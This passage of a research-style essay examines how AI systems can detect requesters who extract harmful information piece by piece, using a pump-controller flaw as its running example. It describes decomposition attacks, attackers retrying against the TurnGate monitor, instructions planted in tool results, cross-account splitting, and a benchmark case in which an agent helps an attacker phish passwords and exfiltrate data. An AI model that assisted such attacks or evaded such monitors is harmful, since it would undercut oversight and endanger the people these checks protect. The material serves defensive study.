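*Verified identity or employment* limits what a liar can say. Wolitzky separates cheap talk from "hard" information, where the messages a person can send depend on the truth. An attacker who has no plant can't produce a genuine confirmation from plant management. However, once most honest people can provide such proof, failing to provide it looks suspicious. In the table, the operator who misses the phone call becomes 4.5 times as suspicious, though they may just have gone home. This most harms new employees, contractors and people with good reasons for anonymity.

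Proof of identity also doesn't establish intent, since an employee can attack their own plant. Asking for it takes some privacy from honest people. Someone who sends a stranger an identity document makes an irreversible disclosure too, perhaps to a fake support desk, and the recipient then has another file that could leak. A callback to a published number needs much less personal data than a passport scan, so there is good reason to prefer it even if it is slightly less accurate.

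The holder of information may be able to look up whether someone has permission to receive it. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should verify permission and never infer it from behaviour. They propose a separate record of what someone has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified grant or withdrawal of consent could change it. An agent holding a client's records could check such a list to decide which other agents may receive them, so politeness, fluency or a long friendly conversation would not affect the decision.

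AI laboratories also run vetted-access programmes, in which they approve organisations in advance for models or answers that they withhold from the public. The main advantage is that one expensive check covers many requests. If vetting an organisation costs 60 and the organisation then makes 40 requests, the cost is 1.5 per request. The danger is that a single wrong approval can let through many harmful requests, and anyone who hijacks an approved account inherits its reputation. Vetting probably also favours large, well-known organisations. A two-person water utility may need the help more than a national one but have nobody to fill in the application.

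A *delay* by itself is weak evidence. It discourages impatient attackers, but its value of 0.5 in the table is less than the harm of 1 that the earlier example assumed for a few days' delay. Delay is much more useful when the agent uses the time, for example to make the phone call.

*Human review* is expensive, so it has to be selective. If it costs 4 per case, the pass rates in the table make it worthwhile only when the posterior probability that a request is hostile is between about 0.6% and 2.4%. The support agent should therefore handle the average request itself, send the one from a free email account (1.5%) to a colleague, and refuse without review above 2.4%. Reviewing every request would cost more than it saved, and a reviewer who saw 199 honest requests for every hostile one could easily start approving them by habit.

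A reviewer who reads only the transcript may be fooled by the same story that fooled the AI system. The reviewer's judgment then partly repeats the system's, and the pass rate for hostile requesters could be well above 20%. A reviewer helps most by doing something the system can't, such as calling a colleague who knows the plant. Review also delays honest requesters further and shows what they wrote to another stranger.

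A *decoy* is false information that only a hostile requester would be likely to use. The support agent might include the network address of a fake controller that the manufacturer monitors. With the table's numbers, a hostile requester is 500 times as likely as a legitimate one to connect to it, so a connection raises the probability of hostility from 0.5% to 72%, far more than any other check in the table. But half of attackers never connect, so not connecting is only weak evidence of good intent, and the decoy is worth no more than the phone call. Decoys are therefore better at supporting an accusation than at clearing someone for release.

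A holder who uses decoys lies to every requester, including the honest ones. A fake address that an operator never uses does little direct harm, but a fake repair instruction could wreck a pump. Even harmless decoys reduce trust, because operators who hear about them have to wonder whether the next safety notice is real. An AI system may also have rules against this kind of deception. Anthropic wants Claude to almost never lie to the people it deals with, so it would be hard to justify Claude planting a decoy itself.

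### AI agents that choose between asking and acting

Several groups in 2026 built or tested AI agents that weigh the value of a question before asking it. The groups were mostly trying to help users who had left something out, but their results also show how well a language model can calculate a question's value.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the choice between asking and acting "clarify or commit". Their agent starts with a probability for each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it simulates the possible answers, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise commits to an action. The researchers compared this method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure,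 and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a set level.

The tests covered a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question in a test that combined the guessing game (1 point for the right animal) with diagnosis (10 points for the right disease). These are the average scores with Gemini:

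| Cost per question | Clarify-or-commit agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The comparison is demanding because the researchers tried nine settings and chose the best alternative separately for each penalty on asking. Still, the agent did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking. An agent that valued questions correctly would have stopped asking, so this one must have overestimated what the answers were worth. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals, which is a bad sign for using the method on something as hard to judge as intent.

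*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, REVOIR, which allows for open-ended questions and for users who correct the agent after it acts. In one test, agents cooked in a simulated household for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 percentage points.

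In their other test, which used ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a limit. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, both came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when the agent's first answer was final. Asking the 30% requester for a version number is the same mistake, because the answer would be informative but wouldn't change the decision. They also found that telling a standard agent to reason for longer made it ask fewer questions but didn't consistently improve its accuracy.

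When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first and let them object. That is sensible for a factual question, but a support agent can't do the same when a disclosure is irreversible.

How much does it matter when the answer comes? Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary piece of information from 84 task descriptions and then supplied it at set points while an agent was working. Across four models, this took more than 6,000 runs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of missing information (what the user wanted done, and which data to use):

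| Share of task done when the answer arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Data source, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a lot at the start and hardly at all later. The paper's abstract contains a stronger claim, that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. The code repair results mostly contradict this, since even very late answers about the goal were much better than no answer. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences in the table mean little.

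Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment, because an answer can improve only the part of the work that doesn't already depend on a wrong guess. A full release commits everything in one step, so any question about intent has to come before it. The models were not good at timing their questions. In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks where agents could ask at any time, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

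Wang and colleagues studied an agent that checks its own memory before acting. For example, if it stored a customer's address sixty days ago, it can reasonably use the address to post printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. Their system, AMV-Guard, identifies the stored facts that an action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It then checks a fact only if the result could change the decision enough to make the check worthwhile.

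They tested it on 640 simulated tasks, three times each. Always going ahead led to harmful actions in 67% of cases. Running every available check still led to harm in 24%, which suggests that checking helps only if the agent also knows when to decline. AMV-Guard and a simpler version with a fixed checking policy both had no harmful actions at the gate, but AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks and went ahead in 44% of cases instead of 39%. (Counting errors in the agent's original plan, which the gate wasn't designed to catch, about 7% of runs with either version caused harm.)

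The problem of paired questions had a large effect on how many safe actions the gate let through. It let through just 17% when it considered one check at a time and 100% when it looked two checks ahead, with no harmful actions getting through in either case. On a second set of tasks, a reduced version of the gate cut checking costs by 21% compared with the fixed policy, but 7.9% of cases were still harmful and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

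### When the user may lie

None of these experiments included a user who chose answers to mislead the agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues explicitly model a cooperative game, in which the agent and the user want the same result, though they also tested an inattentive user. Dong and colleagues assume cooperation implicitly, because their agent predicts each answer by supposing that the user has a certain intent and answers according to it. Gulati and colleagues supplied true answers themselves. In the study by Wang and colleagues, checks could be wrong, but the errors were random, so they were no more likely when someone stood to gain from them.

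If the support agent assumes that its users are cooperative, it expects every hostile requester to answer "Do you run a plant?" with a no. It therefore calculates that the question is worth 4.85, nearly as much as perfect knowledge, when the true value is 0.15. When it asks and hears a yes, it becomes certain that the requester is honest.

At the base rate this does little damage, because the agent would have released the details anyway. But take the requester with the free email account, whose posterior is 1.5%. The right decision is to refuse, which is worth 0. The trusting agent asks its question and releases on a yes, which is worth

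0.985 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.015 × 0.95 × 990 ≈ −4.4

So a free question has made the agent worse off. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free evidence is worth having, because the theorem measures value by the agent's own probabilities, which were wrong here. The agent wouldn't discover the error by planning more carefully either, because, as *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) points out, the standard calculation assumes that the agent uses the same model to plan a question and to interpret the answer.

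The formula doesn't need a special rule for liars, only a different estimate of how hostile requesters answer. For each question, the agent should consider what a hostile requester would say to get the details, given what they can find out or fake, rather than what would be true of them. If a convincing answer is easy to give, the agent should assume that nearly all hostile requesters will give it. The value of asking then drops to about zero, and the agent moves on to something like the phone call.

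Extra questions also help less when the user may be lying than when the user is cooperative, because a prepared liar can answer five easy questions from one script. The agent would do better to ask a single question that the script can't cover. Even a good question becomes less useful as attackers learn to expect it. By the figures in the table, asking for the version number stops helping once about 80% of attackers can supply it. The agent can slow attackers' learning by not telling people which answer failed, but then an honest operator who misread the screen doesn't find out what to correct.

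Questions are still useful for finding out what an honest requester needs, even when the answers are easy to fake. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to choose one but doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an honest operator who has to choose between two sets of instructions has every reason to name the right controller. The support agent can therefore use the clarification methods to decide what to send, as long as it relies on evidence that is harder to fake when deciding whether to send it.

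## Information released in pieces

So far the support agent has released the details of the flaw all at once or not at all, but a requester can also ask for them over several messages. Suppose there are four pieces: the affected software versions, the faulty component, the condition that triggers the fault, and what the controller does next. Each piece is worth 2.5 to an honest operator. Each causes a loss of 20 if it goes to an attacker who still lacks at least one of the others, but an attacker who has all four can cause the full loss of 990.

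An agent that judges each piece alone will use a threshold of 2.5 ÷ 22.5, or 11%. The requester with the free email account has a posterior of 1.5%, and the agent would refuse this person the full details. But if the same person asks for the pieces one at a time, the agent releases all four and counts each as a gain of about 2.2, or 8.7 in total. Together, the four pieces make up the full details, which are worth −5 at this posterior.

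The agent went wrong because most of the loss comes from the combination. It should instead charge each piece with the difference that it makes to what the requester already has:

| Pieces already released | Extra benefit if honest | Extra loss if hostile | Threshold for the next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 11% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 930 | 0.27% |

The fourth is the *completing piece*, the first item that, together with what the holder has already released, is enough to do the harm. Its content may be dull. If the requester had asked in the opposite order, the completing piece would have been the list of software versions.

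At the base rate of 0.5%, releasing three pieces is worth about 7.2 and releasing all four is worth 5, so the agent should stop at three. This assumes that three pieces are useful to an operator. If operators needed all four to protect their pumps, the whole benefit of 10 would come from the last piece, and its threshold would be about 1.1%, close to the original 1%.

AI models are much easier to misuse when a harmful task is split into stages. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, gave three models the same harmful goals as single requests and as conversations of several turns. The average harm score rose from 10% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini. Testing GPT-5-mini on these goals only with single requests would therefore have missed the harm. The study used small models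 and only goals that naturally take at least three stages, so the gap would probably be narrower for harmful requests in general.

### Two records

The holder needs one record of what the requester asked and another of what the holder released. The questions are evidence of intent, so they change the holder's estimate of whether the requester intends harm. The holder also needs to know what it has already released, because that information changes what the requester can do and so determines how much harm the next piece could cause.

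A question that the agent refused belongs only in the first record. If the agent kept only that record, it would treat a requester who received three vague answers the same as one who received three exact ones. It would also miss any information it had volunteered, as the seller's agent did when it revealed its client's lowest price.

The second record should also cover the answer the agent is about to send. Shen and colleagues therefore place their monitor between the AI model and the user. The monitor reads the conversation so far, the new question and the model's draft answer. It then either passes the draft to the user or blocks it and ends the conversation.

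### Stopping at the completing piece

The completing piece marks the danger point that Shen and colleagues define by capability. If Suff = 1 means that the conversation, including the draft answer, is enough to achieve the user's harmful goal, this piece comes at

t* = the first turn at which Suff = 1

or at infinity if no turn qualifies, as in every harmless conversation. The monitor never learns what the goal is. It has to infer from the text that the next answer would be one too many.

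This is a stopping problem like those in sequential testing, but the monitor is trying to find a moment as well as judge a person. Its score depends on when it blocks:

| Conversation | Monitor blocks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | At t* | Reward |
| Harmful | Before t* | Penalty, which can shrink as the block gets closer to t* |
| Harmful | After t* or never | Penalty for a miss |
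| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |

Each reward and penalty is set separately, so a holder can penalize a miss far more than a false alarm. *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the project's web page, illustrates the penalty for blocking early with a conversation whose completing piece comes at turn 4. A monitor that blocks at turn 2 gets no credit under the strictest version of the score, a quarter under an intermediate version, and half under the main version.

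The penalty for stopping an attacker too soon exists because honest people ask the same opening questions. A monitor that blocks attackers at turn 2 will probably block many honest users there too. At the support desk, blocking a hostile requester early does no damage in itself and saves 20 for each piece withheld. The false-alarm penalty already covers the blocked honest users if the data contain enough harmless conversations that begin the same way, so a holder with such data can reasonably make the early penalty small.

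The team trained its monitor, TurnGate, on conversations from the set of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones described earlier, with t* marked in each harmful one. TurnGate is a small model with 4 billion parameters. These are the results on conversations held back from training:

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
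| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Small model trained on whole conversations | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, half of them earlier than necessary. Its early blocks came on average a little under halfway to the piece that would have completed the attack. The small model in the fourth row missed even fewer attacks, but it interrupted 39% of harmless conversations because it was trained only on whether each conversation as a whole was harmful, not on when the danger began.

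The table doesn't show how much reading the answers helps. The version of GPT-5.2 that could see the answers missed more attacks but disturbed fewer harmless users than the version that couldn't, and the two had different instructions. TurnGate's advantage in this comparison may therefore come mostly from its training.

At the support desk, a monitor with TurnGate's error rates would be worth

0.995 × 0.834 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.177 × 990 ≈ 7.4

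per request, ignoring the value of partial answers. This beats the 5 from releasing everything to everyone. However, for every 1,000 requesters it would interrupt about 165 honest people and 4 hostile ones. Real customers might fare better, because the harmless conversations in the test deliberately used the same technical vocabulary as the attacks.

TurnGate missed more attacks in subjects it had not been trained on. In cybersecurity conversations, a version trained on cybersecurity missed 21% of attacks, while one trained on chemistry missed 50%. In chemistry conversations, the chemistry version missed 12% and the cybersecurity version missed 41%. A manufacturer that bought such a monitor ready-made would need to test it on conversations about pumps.

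Protection also fell sharply when the attacker could try again. In a live test against TurnGate, an automated attacker could change its approach after being blocked. It achieved 26% of its goals with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds, compared with about 77% against the best of the other monitors.

If 68% of attackers eventually succeeded at the support desk, the monitor would be worth about 4.9 per request, slightly less than having no monitor. It would still turn away honest operators but would only delay most attackers. Honest operators can try again too, which would recover some of that loss. After a block, the agent should therefore carry both records into the next attempt, and treat a requester who returns with a slightly different version of a blocked question as more suspicious than a new requester.

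### When an agent acts as well as answers

When AI agents use tools, harm can begin before the attacker's goal is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps an attacker steal a company's financial data over 72 messages. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects employees' passwords from the replies and logs in. It commits to sending the data to the attacker at message 67 and sends it at message 68.

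Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window* as the period from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action until the action that achieves the overall goal. Here it runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early, because an unsent draft harms nobody, and a flag at message 71 is too late. For a pure release of information, where the earlier pieces do little harm, the window shrinks to the piece that completes the information.

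The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts:

- 1,165 in which a user gives the agent a series of small tasks, which add up to something harmful in 582 cases
- 582 more harmful series with unrelated harmless tasks mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts that end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 in which a tool result, such as an email, contains a planted instruction

On the split-up tasks, most monitors were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one. The best monitor reached 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next table shows four monitors built on the same model, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

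| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first step picks out as relevant | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of these four. AUC depends only on the highest score a transcript receives, so an alarm at message 1 counts the same as one at message 68. The timing figures are themselves somewhat generous, because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm levels on the same data they used for scoring. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

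Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and they often landed on preparatory steps. Some were only technically early, because the monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it, which is a good time to intervene. When Pramod and colleagues allowed a margin of four messages, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

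The transcripts that end in a refusal are stronger evidence of a real problem. In some of them, the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun, so it never did anything harmful. With most underlying models, monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts, evidently because the requests sounded dangerous.

Whether it is a mistake to flag a refused request depends on which record the flag goes into. Someone who asked for help stealing passwords has revealed something about their intent, even if the agent refused. The holder should count the refused request when it updates its posterior on that person's intent, but it shouldn't record any harm or release of information.

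A monitor has to look at actions because an agent may ignore instructions planted in its conversation. In this part of the benchmark, the harmless transcripts contained the same kind of planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent didn't follow them. A monitor that scored the intent of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When it scored the agent's current action instead, its AUC rose to 0.985.

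### Who decides what is enough

Shen and colleagues used an AI judge to mark the turn at which a conversation contained enough information. They then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier. Both models judged only from the text, since nobody could safely try out the instructions. Shen and colleagues describe the marked turns as estimates that may change with the choice of judge and what the attacker already knows.

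Pramod and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 mark the message where harm began in each transcript, then gave 40 of the transcripts to a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models chose the same message in 27 cases, or 67.5%, and disagreed mostly about whether an action was harmful at all. Two separate runs of Claude agreed in 37 cases, so checking a model's labels only against the same model will make them look more reliable than they are. No human marked these transcripts. If judges often disagree about the right moment, a monitor's score for identifying it exactly isn't very informative, and the share of attacks stopped in time is a better measure.

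What the attacker already knows matters more, because it can move the completing piece to the start of the conversation. An attacker who has found three of the four pump details elsewhere needs only one more. Suppose 10% of attackers are in this position and always ask for the piece they lack. The first piece the agent releases then costs on average

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 930 = 111

and its threshold falls from 11% to about 2.2%. A beginner, meanwhile, might not be able to use all four pieces. Shen and colleagues' standard of "a capable actor" is a sensible compromise, but a holder with a good idea of who might attack it can do better by averaging over them.

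For a single flaw, the manufacturer's engineers are probably the best judges of which combinations of facts would be enough for an attack. They can list these combinations in advance, and the support agent only has to check its record against the list. An AI service that answers questions about all of chemistry can't prepare such a list, so it has to rely on a model's judgment of each conversation.

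### Measuring what the recipient learned

A test for sufficiency gives only yes or no. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a continuous measure based on the recipient's beliefs. It starts with a harmful question and the probability that the recipient gives to the correct answer, before and after the conversation:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) ÷ p(before))

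With natural logarithms, a rise in probability from 10% to 90% is a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the recipient still has almost no idea of the answer.

Suppose a requester knows that the fault is in one of four components, thinks each equally likely, and asks about the wrong ones in turn:

| Answers so far | Belief in the right component | Total leakage |
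|---|---|---|
| One "no" | 33% | 0.10 |
| Two | 50% | 0.35 |
| Three | 100% | 1.39 |

An agent that judged each "no" as if it were the first would count 0.10 three times and get a total of 0.29. The agent also can't answer "no" about the wrong components and refuse to comment on the right one, because the refusal would reveal the answer. It has to decline the whole series of questions from the start.

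To avoid the undercount, Glukhov and colleagues set the limit on each answer by the recipient who would learn most from it, among those the holder considers possible. If the expected leakage per answer is at most ε for that recipient, they prove that k answers leak at most

k × ε + a term for how far the answers depend on each other

The extra term disappears in some cases, such as when every answer follows from a single fixed fact. A holder that wants total leakage below 1 over 20 answers must then keep the leakage from each answer below 0.05.

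This protection can greatly reduce how much honest users learn. One method in the paper gives the real answer with a fixed probability and an empty one otherwise. If a real answer could leak 1.39 and the limit is 0.05, honest users get a real answer only 3.6% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any such guarantee, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from the harmful knowledge. A plant operator and an attacker who need the same facts about the same flaw are close to the worst case.

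Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to the history of data privacy. Organisations once tried to make records anonymous by removing names, but the remaining details together could still identify someone. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, instead limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. The comparison is useful, but a limit on belief fits some harms better than others, because someone who knows the correct answer to a question about a weapon may still be unable to build one.

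Researchers have since used simpler measures. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of leaks from AI models' training data, counts the distinct items a model has disclosed since the first turn. An email address doesn't count if the requester typed it first, and it counts only once if the model repeats it. A holder can easily keep such a count, but it gives a harmless detail the same weight as one that completes the sensitive information.

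Some leaks happen quickly. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked protected values in 970 runs of conversations between AI agents. A value leaked in 311 runs, and in 60.5% of those the first leak came between the first and third turns. Requests to confirm a value drew it out 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9–2.7% for other kinds of message. A "yes" to a correct guess makes the recipient certain in one step, so a holder that watches only for gradual leaks over long conversations would miss many of these.

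### Budgets and general answers

The two records are most useful if they limit what the holder does next, for example through a budget for the total disclosure about each sensitive item. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for AI agents that work with private files but rely on a more powerful cloud model for planning. The cloud model sees only an abstract description of the files. A gatekeeper on the user's side tracks how much has been disclosed about each object and stops when that object's budget runs out. Separate budgets make sense because fully exposing one file can do the damage even if the average exposure is low.

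On 60 tasks, the system disclosed none of the items marked as sensitive and lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness. Planning may be an unusually favourable case, since a planner can often plan well without the private details. Yu and colleagues also don't promise protection against someone who already knows a great deal about the files.

At the support desk, the agent should track the budget by flaw, so that a requester can't reset it by changing the subject. The agent also needs to decide in advance which piece to withhold. If it refuses whichever piece a requester asks for last, the order of the questions determines which piece honest operators don't get. Worse, two requesters who ask in different orders can combine their answers to get all four pieces. Withholding the same piece from everyone prevents this. The agent should choose the piece that operators need least, as long as attackers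 can't easily find it elsewhere.

When a specific answer would exceed the budget, the agent can often give a general one. This is the same idea as the protective advice to take the controller off the internet, applied to each turn. *Contextual Candour* (2026) trains models to match the level of detail to what the recipient has permission to know. In business and medical tests, the training greatly reduced leaks while keeping answers correct and useful. However, the tests used synthetic and adapted data, and AI judges decided what counted as a leak.

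Guo and colleagues built a monitor with more choices than TurnGate's pass or block. It can let the model answer normally, ask about the user's purpose, limit the content of an answer, steer towards a related safe goal, or refuse. Training rewards it for staying silent in harmless conversations and for intervening only once or twice in harmful ones. They report that it made harmful conversations much safer while seldom refusing harmless requests. Content limits are probably more reliable than questions about purpose, which a user can answer with a prepared lie.

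Four general answers about the same component may together reveal as much as one specific answer, so the agent should record general answers too.

### The limits of memory

If a record lasts only as long as the conversation, the requester can avoid it by starting a new conversation. The support desk should therefore keep its records by customer, or by plant where several people share the work. However, three engineers at one plant may each ask about a different part of the controller, and a shared record would make them look like one person collecting pieces.

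Some monitors look for related requests across accounts. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to an AI model for review. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while flagging 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the ratio was 10 to 1, the new monitor caught 81–87% but raised more false alarms. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

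The improvement is useful, but a third of the campaigns still got through, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic. A big AI service may have thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one. Cruder methods are much worse. In tests for *TwinGate* (2026), a defence for traffic that a service can't trace to accounts, a monitor that reviewed a window of requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

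Better software can't remove this limit completely. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a service can't tell which answers end up with the same person, it can't both spare honest users and stop a persistent attacker. The support desk therefore needs something beyond the conversations, such as verified customer accounts. Otherwise it has to withhold the same piece from everyone and accept the loss to honest operators.

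Longer memory also means keeping more information about honest people, including what they asked and which weaknesses their plants may have. A thief could use a list of plants with the faulty controller to choose targets. The manufacturer should therefore store only what it needs to recognise a completing piece, and delete the record once most plants have installed the patch.

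## Requesters who hide their intent

A customer record helps the support agent recognise a completing piece, but an attacker can also use one to build trust. Suppose an account has received the manufacturer's confidential notices about minor flaws for three years, and nobody has traced an attack to it. The account holder now asks for the details of the pump flaw. An honest operator and an attacker waiting for something valuable would have the same record.

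If the agent assumes that a hostile requester has a 30% chance of misusing each notice, it will expect only 2.8% of hostile requesters to get through ten notices with a clean record. After ten clean notices, its posterior probability that the requester is hostile would fall from 0.5% to 0.014%. But if half of hostile requesters are patient and misuse nothing, 51% get through, and the posterior falls only to 0.26%. Ninety more clean notices would lower it to about 0.25%, and it could never fall below that. When requesters control the evidence, the agent has to consider what a hostile one would gain by behaving well.

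### Cashing in on a reputation

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models people deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful service. Sobel also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

In a two-step example, again with invented numbers, the manufacturer first sends a notice about a minor flaw and later considers sending the details of the pump flaw. The manufacturer always learns of misuse and then closes the account.

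| | Minor notice | Pump flaw details |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to an honest operator | 1 | 10 |
| Loss if an attacker misuses it | 99 | 990 |
| Attacker's gain from misusing it | 20 | 200 |

The threshold is 1% for both items, so at the base rate of 0.5% the agent will send the pump details to anyone with a clean record. An attacker can gain 20 now or 200 later, so every attacker behaves well while the stakes are low and attacks when they are high. Until then, honest and hostile requesters behave identically, which means good conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the posterior stays at 0.5%.

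For a more suspicious group, such as requesters with free email accounts (1.5%), no simple policy is stable. If the agent always sent the pump details after a clean record, every attacker would wait for them, and each release would be worth −5 on average. If the agent never sent them, every attacker would misuse the minor notice. Only honest requesters would then have clean records, so the agent would do better by releasing the details to them.

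The stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a mixture in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The agent sends the details to 10% of requesters with clean records, which makes waiting worth 10% × 200 = 20 to an attacker, the same as misusing the notice. About 66% of attackers wait, and the posterior after a clean record is

(0.015 × 0.663) ÷ (0.015 × 0.663 + 0.985) ≈ 1%

So good conduct lowers the posterior from 1.5% to 1%, exactly the threshold, and nine honest operators in ten still don't get the details.

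A clean record therefore supports releasing an item only if it is worth less to an attacker than everything they would lose by misusing it. The decision depends on how likely the requester is to misuse the particular item requested. An attacker who is waiting for the pump flaw is very unlikely to misuse another minor notice, so the agent can safely keep sending those even to a customer it finds fairly suspicious. A customer who is about to close their account has nothing to lose, so their past conduct is a poor guide to what they will do with the last item.

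In the model in Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, an agent decides in each period whether to keep up costly good conduct or quit permanently. A "strong" agent always continues, while a "weak" one may be tempted to quit, and the temptation varies with outside conditions that everyone can see. In equilibrium, the agent's reputation improves only when the agent resists a stronger temptation than any it has faced before.

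Their agents are most tempted when stakes are low, because "stakes" means what an agent earns by continuing. An oil company, for example, is most tempted to drop its green projects when demand for oil is weak. At the support desk, the temptation is greatest when the information is most valuable, but the same reasoning applies. Forty clean notices worth 20 each to an attacker are no better evidence than one, while a single clean notice worth 60 would be new evidence.

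People don't seem to allow for this. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) paired receivers with senders for 20 rounds of messages. Some senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver guessed wrong. Receivers learned after each round whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted several times as much as the others.

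In the main version, where 20% of senders were computers, 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth round, twice the share that standard game theory predicts. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. They made up about 22% of all senders (80% × 28%), so a receiver who had seen four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing one of them than a computer. Yet 57% of such receivers kept becoming more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% became more cautious in that round.

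Experience helped receivers resist the trick. In the last two of five games, 30% of receivers who had already met it showed the cautious pattern, against 3% of those who hadn't. In another version, receivers knew from the start that human senders wanted to mislead them, and after two games the trick no longer worked noticeably better than other tactics. A support desk may not get that practice, since one successful attack on the pumps could cause the entire loss.

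### A thief who may not exist

A patient attacker can also take a little at a time. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) analyses a game between an account holder and a thief who may or may not exist. The title refers to frauds such as rounding off thousands of transactions and keeping the fractions of a penny. The paper also gives the example of a spy who steals classified information and must weigh how much to take against the risk of detection.

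The account holder sees a balance, X, which goes up and down at random. If there is a thief, theft also reduces it:

X = random fluctuations − total stolen so far

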